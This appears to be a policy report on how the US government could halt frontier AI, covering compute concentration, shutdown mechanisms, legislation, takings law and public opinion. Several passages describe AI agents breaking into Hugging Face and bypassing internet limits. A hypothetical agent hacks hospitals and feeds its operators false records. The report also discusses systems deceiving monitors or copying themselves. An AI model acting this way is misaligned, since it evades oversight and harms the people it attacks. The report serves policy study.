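These scores are rough judgments, and ten cases are too few to separate conditions that often occur together. Still, every halt that held or mostly held had a register and visible violations. Having few operators mattered less, since the government closed thousands of banks.

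The shutdowns probably owe a good deal of their success to the willingness of the people ordered to stop. Bankers wanted relief from runs, and pilots wanted to land. The gold mine owners are the main exception. They objected to the order, and some had enough supplies to keep operating, but they closed anyway. With Tesla, by contrast, officials could easily see the violation but lacked the political support to stop it.

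A substitute can make a halt easier to tolerate but less effective. Customers who lost Fable 5 could move to another model, so the order probably did little to reduce overall AI use.

### Who has the chips

Frontier AI meets several of these conditions because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had about a quarter.

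The companies that develop AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Officials could therefore send a halt order to the provider as well as the developer, which would be useful if the developer refused to obey.

Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its middle estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Epoch AI puts the world total in operation at about 16 million:

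five developers' share = (1.74 + 1.58 + 1.19 + 1.00 + 0.62) ÷ 16 ≈ 38 percent

The individual estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But an order to these five developers would probably leave more than half of the world's AI chips available to others. An order to the large cloud companies would cover much of the rest.

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is AI services, so these shares are a loose guide to who could stop an AI company. The three firms' combined share has fallen by one point in a year, based on the changes reported in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Amazon lost three points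 and Google gained three. Newer firms such as CoreWeave have won a small part of the market.

The biggest data centers are easy to find. The largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images and public permits, and found that 13 of them in the United States held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

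The remaining capacity is spread over many more buildings. Harvard researchers studied 403 very large American data centers operating up to April 2025, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*. Their lead author said there are now more than twice as many, that another 2,000 are planned or under development, and that the industry is "growing faster than anyone can track it". Not all of these buildings run AI, so an inspector looking for a particular model would have to know which ones to rule out.

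### Withdrawing a hosted model

An order to withdraw a hosted model would go to the developer and to any cloud company that also sold access to it. Officials could test compliance by sending the model a request, but they would need access to the developer's internal records to check whether its own employees were still using the model.

Cognitive scientist Ben Bergen argues in KPBS's *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* that a kill switch suits an assembly line better than a language model. An assembly line is in one building with one source of power, while a model may be running in data centers around the world. That makes a model very hard to stop by cutting the power. The number of locations matters much less when the developer cooperates, because its engineers can remotely withdraw the model from every data center, as Anthropic's did in June.

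The order would not cover copies the developer has already handed over. The Pentagon's copies of Claude are one example, and businesses can also license a model to run on computers they control. Officials would have to get a list of those customers from the developer and order each one to stop.

### Stopping one large training run

An order to stop a single training run would go to the developer and to the owner of the data center. If the chips then went idle, the site's electricity use would drop sharply. But the developer might use them for something else, and an electricity meter can't show whether chips are training the forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

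Inspectors would therefore have to look at the work itself. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready the necessary tools are. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of advanced AI. They rated inspections and controls at the data center as highly ready, meaning that these face no technical obstacle. They gave their lowest grade, reserved for tools without a working prototype, to monitoring through software or features built into the chips.

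Developers regularly save the unfinished model during a training run, so a company could stop the run and resume from the latest saved version later or on other machines. A court order would have to cover those saved versions as well as the run.

Developers can stop training when they want to, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of theirs in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It did so for two weeks on its latest models and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

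OpenAI went further in September, after stopping a training run in which an agent got around the limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

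*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are reluctant to turn off their sources of revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs instead of taking models offline. In 2026 two of the largest developers did stop valuable work, which counts against this claim. But the August pauses covered training and testing, not products on sale, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The evidence, which comes mainly from the companies' own statements, shows that a halt is technically and commercially bearable for some weeks. It is little help in predicting how a developer would react to an order it thought mistaken.

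OpenAI is also making its AI agents easier to stop quickly. Under its new procedures, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says, in hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. A company whose staff regularly pause agents should find it easier to carry out a government halt order, as air traffic controllers did when the government grounded flights in 2001.

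### Stopping all frontier training

To stop all frontier training, the government would have to issue orders to every frontier developer and to the companies that own large clusters, which are groups of chips linked to work on one model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that enforcing such a halt for long would require governments to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory onward, and restrict research that made training cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. People could keep using existing models, which would make the halt less costly.

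The United States could do much of this at home, but an American order would not reach developers in other countries. Barnett thinks states will accept a long halt only if they can verify that their rivals have stopped too. Smuggled chips would be hard to find, and governments might not want foreign inspectors in their military data centers.

Barnett's main argument is that the option of a halt is disappearing. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and it might be impossible to collect them again once they have spread. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation. Estimates of this improvement range from 3 times to 60 times a year. If a model needs a certain number of chips today, and the type of chip and the length of training stay the same, then:

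chips needed after t years = chips needed now ÷ (yearly improvement)ᵗ

A model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years if the requirement falls at the slowest estimated rate, and about 28 if it falls at the fastest. Officials could probably find nearly every cluster of 11,000 chips, but they would have no hope of finding every group of 28. The case for urgency therefore depends heavily on which estimate is right.

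Epoch AI's figures, however, show AI hardware becoming more concentrated. The five largest owners' share has been rising, and the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Barnett accepts that most capacity is concentrated but replies that what matters is the absolute number of chips out of reach. He has a point. Companies had bought the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the 29 percent that the five largest owners did not hold comes to 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using. But much of that 29 percent is not hidden, because it belongs to well-known companies such as SpaceXAI and CoreWeave.

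Training might also get cheaper more slowly during a halt. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models. If researchers need large numbers of chips to discover better methods, limiting chips would slow those discoveries. Limiting chips would help less if AI systems became able to do the research themselves, which is one reason Barnett wants governments to act before that happens.

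A short halt avoids most of the problem. Three months of progress would reduce the 100,000 chips to about 76,000 at the lowest estimated rate and about 36,000 at the highest. Either number would still fill a conspicuous building. Barnett himself thinks that only a halt of more than a few months would require restrictions on research.

His argument is also hard to test because, as he concedes, nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance which model will be dangerous enough to matter. He concludes that governments should prepare early. A skeptic could answer that the same uncertainty would justify controls at any time, whatever the evidence. Some of the preparations he recommends, such as reporting requirements and a count of existing chips, would be fairly cheap. Others would have real drawbacks, including his suggestion that governments restrict small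 buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent from cloud companies instead.

Chip manufacturing is a narrower chokepoint than chip use. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, which would involve dozens of advanced factories. Rival countries could verify it from satellite images and electricity use. But most of those factories are in East Asia, so the United States would need other governments to agree. A moratorium would also take a long time to work, because companies could keep training AI on the chips they already had.

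The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips need a valid license to run. A regulator could then stop a cluster by withdrawing its license. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attempts to bypass them. Chips already sold without the feature would keep working.

### Recalling copied or published weights

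Nobody could carry out an order to recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded. The developer could stop distributing them and websites could delete their copies, but the government would have no list of the people who had kept one. When the government recalled gold coin in 1933, it at least knew roughly how much had not been turned in.

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett writes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use is much harder than preventing its training. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for an unreleased model. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves more along the way, so even an honest developer could not prove it had destroyed them all.

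If only a small group had received the weights, officials might be able to stop further spread, but they could not be sure that no one had made another copy. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warned that a leak or theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an AI emergency. It recommended protecting the weights before developers build sufficiently capable systems, and holding regular drills.

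A halt could still limit how widely people used a published model. The number of users a model can serve depends on how many chips run it, so a business with millions of customers has to rent or own a great many. Cloud companies could refuse to run the model, which would remove it from most commercial services. This would reduce the danger from large-scale use, such as automated fraud, but would do little if one person with one copy could cause a disaster.

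The methods that might make published weights easier to control are not ready. Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest readiness grade to models that run only on particular hardware and to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. They rated limits on publication as highly ready. The government's best opportunity to control a model is therefore before release, but the White House's review framework reportedly exempts open-source models.

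Future systems might also copy themselves from one computer to another without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even these might fail.

### Cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, concludes that if a developer could not or would not stop an AI system, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough. The paper treats cutting power as the last of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise.

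| Step | Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the business using it | The system hides its activity, or people are not watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no one knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
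| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has been compromised |
| 5 | Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center landlord | There are many firms to reach, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

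Even the first step, detection, is unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

Colgan and colleagues point out that several steps could fail together. A capable system might deceive the people who would otherwise shut it down, or feed them false monitoring data. Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened, but they are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.

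In one example, a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false records of its activity. The original developer can't switch it off, because the license gave the developer no control over the adapted copy. The agent would be hard to halt even though nobody has published any weights.

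Cutting the grid connection might not stop the agent either, because data centers have their own backup power. About 70 of them in Virginia automatically switched to it at once in July 2024, when a high-voltage line failed, and about 40 did so in February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Christie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2026). Each time, the grid lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, which it could handle, but an executive at the grid operator worried about what a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 would do. Officials who disconnected several of the largest sites in one region might therefore cause blackouts for everyone else while the computers kept running.

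Some data centers will depend on the grid even less. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on-site generation is moving from backup to permanent supply, and TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines for new sites. To stop a data center with its own turbines, officials would have to get the operator's help or enter the site.

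The federal government has some emergency power over electricity. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that an October order allowed a distributor to tell large customers to switch to their backup supplies if necessary. The order was meant to save electricity for other users. A data center that obeyed could keep running its models, so the order is a poor precedent for shutting one down.

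Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved do not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, most likely against the data center's operator, but they worry about how long this would take. In the 1946 coal dispute, a judge issued a restraining order the day the government asked for it, so the hearing itself need not cause much delay. But the government knew exactly whom to sue and had a contract to sue over. With a rogue AI agent, officials might spend most of their time finding out which building it was in and who controlled the machines. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

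## Legal authority, compensation and public support for an AI halt

Suppose the president fears that the next AI models will be too dangerous to control, and orders OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI to stop frontier training for 90 days. The order lets them keep selling their existing models. Officials know who these developers are and where most of their large data centers are, so they could probably enforce the order for three months. A developer that objected would go to court, where a judge would first ask what Congress had authorized.

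### Three legal bases for the order

If the president cited no statute, the order would probably fall into what Justice Robert Jackson, in the steel case, called the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither granted nor refused a power to stop AI training. The Senate came closest to considering a shutdown law on September 16, 2026, when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring developers to build an emergency shutdown into their models. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), but one senator's objection is poor evidence of what Congress wants.

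The president would still have a weak case. He would have to argue that the danger left no time to ask Congress, which is hard to reconcile with an order lasting 90 days. His case would be stronger if an AI system were already attacking power stations, but the attack would justify shutting down the system responsible, not stopping training at five companies.

The developers might not sue. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all supported slower development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An order covering all of them would keep each from losing ground to the others. But a developer that supports slowing down might still oppose a presidential order to do so, and a single lawsuit would be enough to test the order.

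The president could instead invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, the act lets him "prevent or prohibit" the use of property in which a foreigner has any interest. Government lawyers could point to foreign investors in the AI companies and to the risk that foreign spies would steal the new models. Both arguments are strained, because a foreign shareholder does not ordinarily own an interest in each of a company's computers, and the main danger would come from American models.

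In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize President Trump's emergency tariffs. Six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, so that part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion is binding. Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case.

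The binding part of the ruling would only slightly weaken the president's case for a halt, because a halt is not a tax and the act mentions prohibitions. The major questions doctrine could still be an obstacle, even though that part of the ruling lacked a majority. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. But all three had accepted it in domestic cases, and a ban on training in American data centers looks domestic. Six justices, including these three, might therefore want clearer authorization from Congress.

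The June order against Anthropic's models also relied on an old export control law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's subsequent argument that the government had enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset but no coherent rules for when to use that power. Export controls would be an even worse fit for the 90-day order, since a company can train a model without giving anyone else access to it.

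A new statute would put the president in Jackson's strongest category, where courts presume that an order is lawful. Several bills before Congress would create some power to stop AI, but they differ widely in what they would stop.

| Bill | Who would order the stop | When | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a specified kind of incident | Not expressly |
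| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | When a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Yes, as part of development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute itself | Until a new department is staffed and has issued safety rules | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | When it decides to use the shutdown | It concerns models for sale |

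The FRONTIER Act would best support the 90-day order if the president could show that the risk was imminent at each of the five companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The House version would stop companies from training or modifying any system that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would last until the new department was ready, so slow hiring could extend it well past 90 days.

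### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act has attracted the most attention of these bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would have no direct access to the developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so a company would have to carry out the order itself.

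A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would have excluded Claude Fable 5 when the Commerce Department acted against it in June 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. The department could avoid excluding new models by treating a company's successive models as one system, or by using its power to revise the definitions every year.

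The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could be:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

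None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model weights, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then check its compliance. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no time limit on orders and does not mention compensation.

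Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. This might be quite cheap for OpenAI, whose annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion, or about $190 million a day, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). But the attorney general could also seek a court order, and a company that disobeyed it would risk a much larger contempt fine.

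The act would give little support to the 90-day order. It requires an incident, and the secretary's order would go to the company involved. The act lists stopping a model from running and cutting off users as actions the secretary could order. The secretary could also order other actions, but a court would be unlikely to read the act as covering training at four companies that had no incident. Passing the bill could weaken the president's position, because a president who stopped training without an incident would be bypassing a procedure Congress had chosen, as Truman did in the steel case.

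The bill addresses only part of Frazier and Lisa Klaassen's complaint about kill switches. It is reasonably clear about who would use the power, but much less clear about when, because its definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. A customer service model that offered unauthorized refunds to please customers might technically qualify. Supporters can reply that the response must be proportionate, so the secretary could not lawfully shut down a whole model over a few refunds. Lieu also argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process, and complained that officials had used an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The bill would have made it clearer to Anthropic how to challenge the June order.

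Other critics doubt that the power would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use it immediately against a cyber intrusion and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the government's standard requires instead of competing on safety. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, points out that an AI agent consists of a model and a small program, called a harness, that directs it. If one company shut off its model, the harness could connect to another company's model, perhaps a foreign one. An order to a single developer would then interrupt the agent only briefly.

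Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in June that the industry had "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". Bill Gates, however, said that AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Monitoring would help officials more in most incidents, since they can't stop an agent they haven't noticed, but they would still need the authority to act once they noticed it.

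By October 19 the bill had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027, since otherwise he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a better position, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November.

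### Whether training is speech

Even with a clear statute, developers could argue that a halt order violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights fit this reasoning poorly, since they consist of billions of numbers that people don't read to learn the developers' ideas.

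The developers would have a better free-speech argument based on what models produce. People use models to write and to find information, and developers make many choices about what a model will say. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. Stopping companies from making a tool that produces text could similarly burden speech.

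The government would answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that it was regulating a dangerous process, regardless of the finished model's output. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore that customers were using for prostitution, even though the books were protected. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that could shut down an app with about 170 million American users, but upheld the law because Congress was concerned with China's access to users' data, not the content of their videos.

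The government would probably win this part of the case, because the order would be temporary, would apply to models of every political slant and would leave existing models available. The order would be much harder to defend if officials exempted a company whose model they found agreeable, or had attacked one of the five companies for its opinions. Anthropic's August victory over the Pentagon concerned that kind of retaliation, and the judge did not have to decide whether a model is speech.

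### Whether the government would have to pay

The government would compare the developers to the gold mining companies, which received nothing in *Central Eureka* because officials had closed their mines without taking possession. The five developers would keep their chips, buildings and model weights, and could use them for anything except frontier training. The government could also cite *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges must weigh the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. Most of these factors would favor a 90-day safety measure.

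The developers would answer that three months matter far more in AI than in real estate. Land keeps most of its value during a ban, but a company three months ahead of its foreign rivals could lose its whole lead. They could also object that five companies should not have to bear the cost of protecting everyone, a burden the Fifth Amendment is meant to spread across all taxpayers.

How officials enforced the order might matter more than either argument. Inspecting a data center for compliance would probably not turn the halt into a taking. But if officials took over the passwords and decided what could run on the machines, or used the idle chips for government safety tests, the data center would begin to resemble the seized coal mine in *Pewee Coal*. The government therefore has a financial reason not to take control of data centers, but it needs to supervise them closely to know that the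 training has stopped.

Reported revenue gives a rough upper limit for what two of the companies could lose if an order stopped their sales as well as their training. Besides Axios's figure for OpenAI, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. If both stayed at those rates:

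revenue over 90 days = ($70 billion + $65 billion) × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $33 billion

Lost profit would be smaller, because the companies would save some of their costs. Under the 90-day order they could also keep selling existing models. If customers unwilling to wait for new models took away a tenth of the companies' revenue, that would be about $3.3 billion. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have large businesses outside AI, so their total revenue would be a poor guide to their losses.

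Idle chips might cost more than lost sales. Epoch AI's estimates give the five developers the equivalent of 6.13 million H100 chips. Assume that half of them would have been used for frontier training and that each costs $2 an hour to rent:

rent on idle chips = 6.13 million × ½ × $2 × 24 hours × 90 days ≈ $13 billion

Both assumptions are guesses, and the companies could reduce this loss by using the chips to serve customers. Still, the total is more than twice the $5 billion in grants that Congress gave the airlines in 2001. A court would probably award the developers nothing for a simple closure. If it found a taking, it would probably base compensation on a fair rent, and the government could owe several billion dollars.

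### Public support

Many Americans say they want AI development to slow down. In a Politico poll that Frazier cites, six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half said development should be paused. An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). About eight in ten called human control over AI an important government priority.

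These pollsters did not ask about a presidential order to five companies. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent of respondents also disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so some of those who want more control might not trust him to exercise it. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, says 81 percent of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so that figure is weak evidence of how voters would react to a halt.

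The midterm elections are better evidence that voters care about the subject. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. But people who object to a data center's noise or electricity use may have no opinion about the AI trained there.

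People accepted the closures of 1933 and 2001 because they had seen the banks fail and the planes crash. The Hugging Face attack alarmed legislators, but most of the public would not have noticed it if OpenAI and Hugging Face had not disclosed it. Everyone could see the outages that disrupted air travel, email and banking in November 2026, but Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack. A president who cited those outages to justify a halt would have to explain why Clayton was wrong.

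A fixed end date would help, as it did with the bank holiday, but the president would need to say what would be different when the 90 days ended. The Treasury used the bank holiday to decide which banks could reopen. Without a test for which training runs could resume, officials would have to either allow the same runs they had just called dangerous or extend the order, and courts and the public would tolerate an extension less than the original order.

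Paying the companies could keep them from suing, but voters who distrust AI companies might resent giving them billions of dollars. Without payment, investors would be unhappy. A halt could also reduce the retirement savings of people who had never used the models. On November 20, a sell-off in AI stocks pulled the S&P 500 down 3.7 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). The sell-off came amid Anthropic's stock market debut and a scandal at Nvidia, when no halt was in prospect.

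Businesses that depend on AI would have less reason to object to the 90-day order, because it would leave the models they use running. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that companies' work could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. He is right about an order to withdraw a model, and small firms that rely on just one would be hit hardest. However, the 90-day order would do nothing about any danger that running models already pose.

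The objection that a halt would make the United States less competitive is harder to answer. Trump says that the United States leads in AI and China is second, and the order would not stop Chinese developers. He and President Xi Jinping agreed in November on "some joint guardrails", but Trump gave no details, so nobody could promise Americans that China would stop too. A single 90-day halt would not erase an American lead of more than three months, but if the lead is shorter, critics would have good reason to call the order reckless.

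Congress could strengthen a halt by ratifying it, as it did with the bank holiday. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Some incoming members have called for a pause, and a president who wanted one could probably get enough votes.

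Trump shows no sign of wanting an AI halt. He has called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override his veto of a halt.
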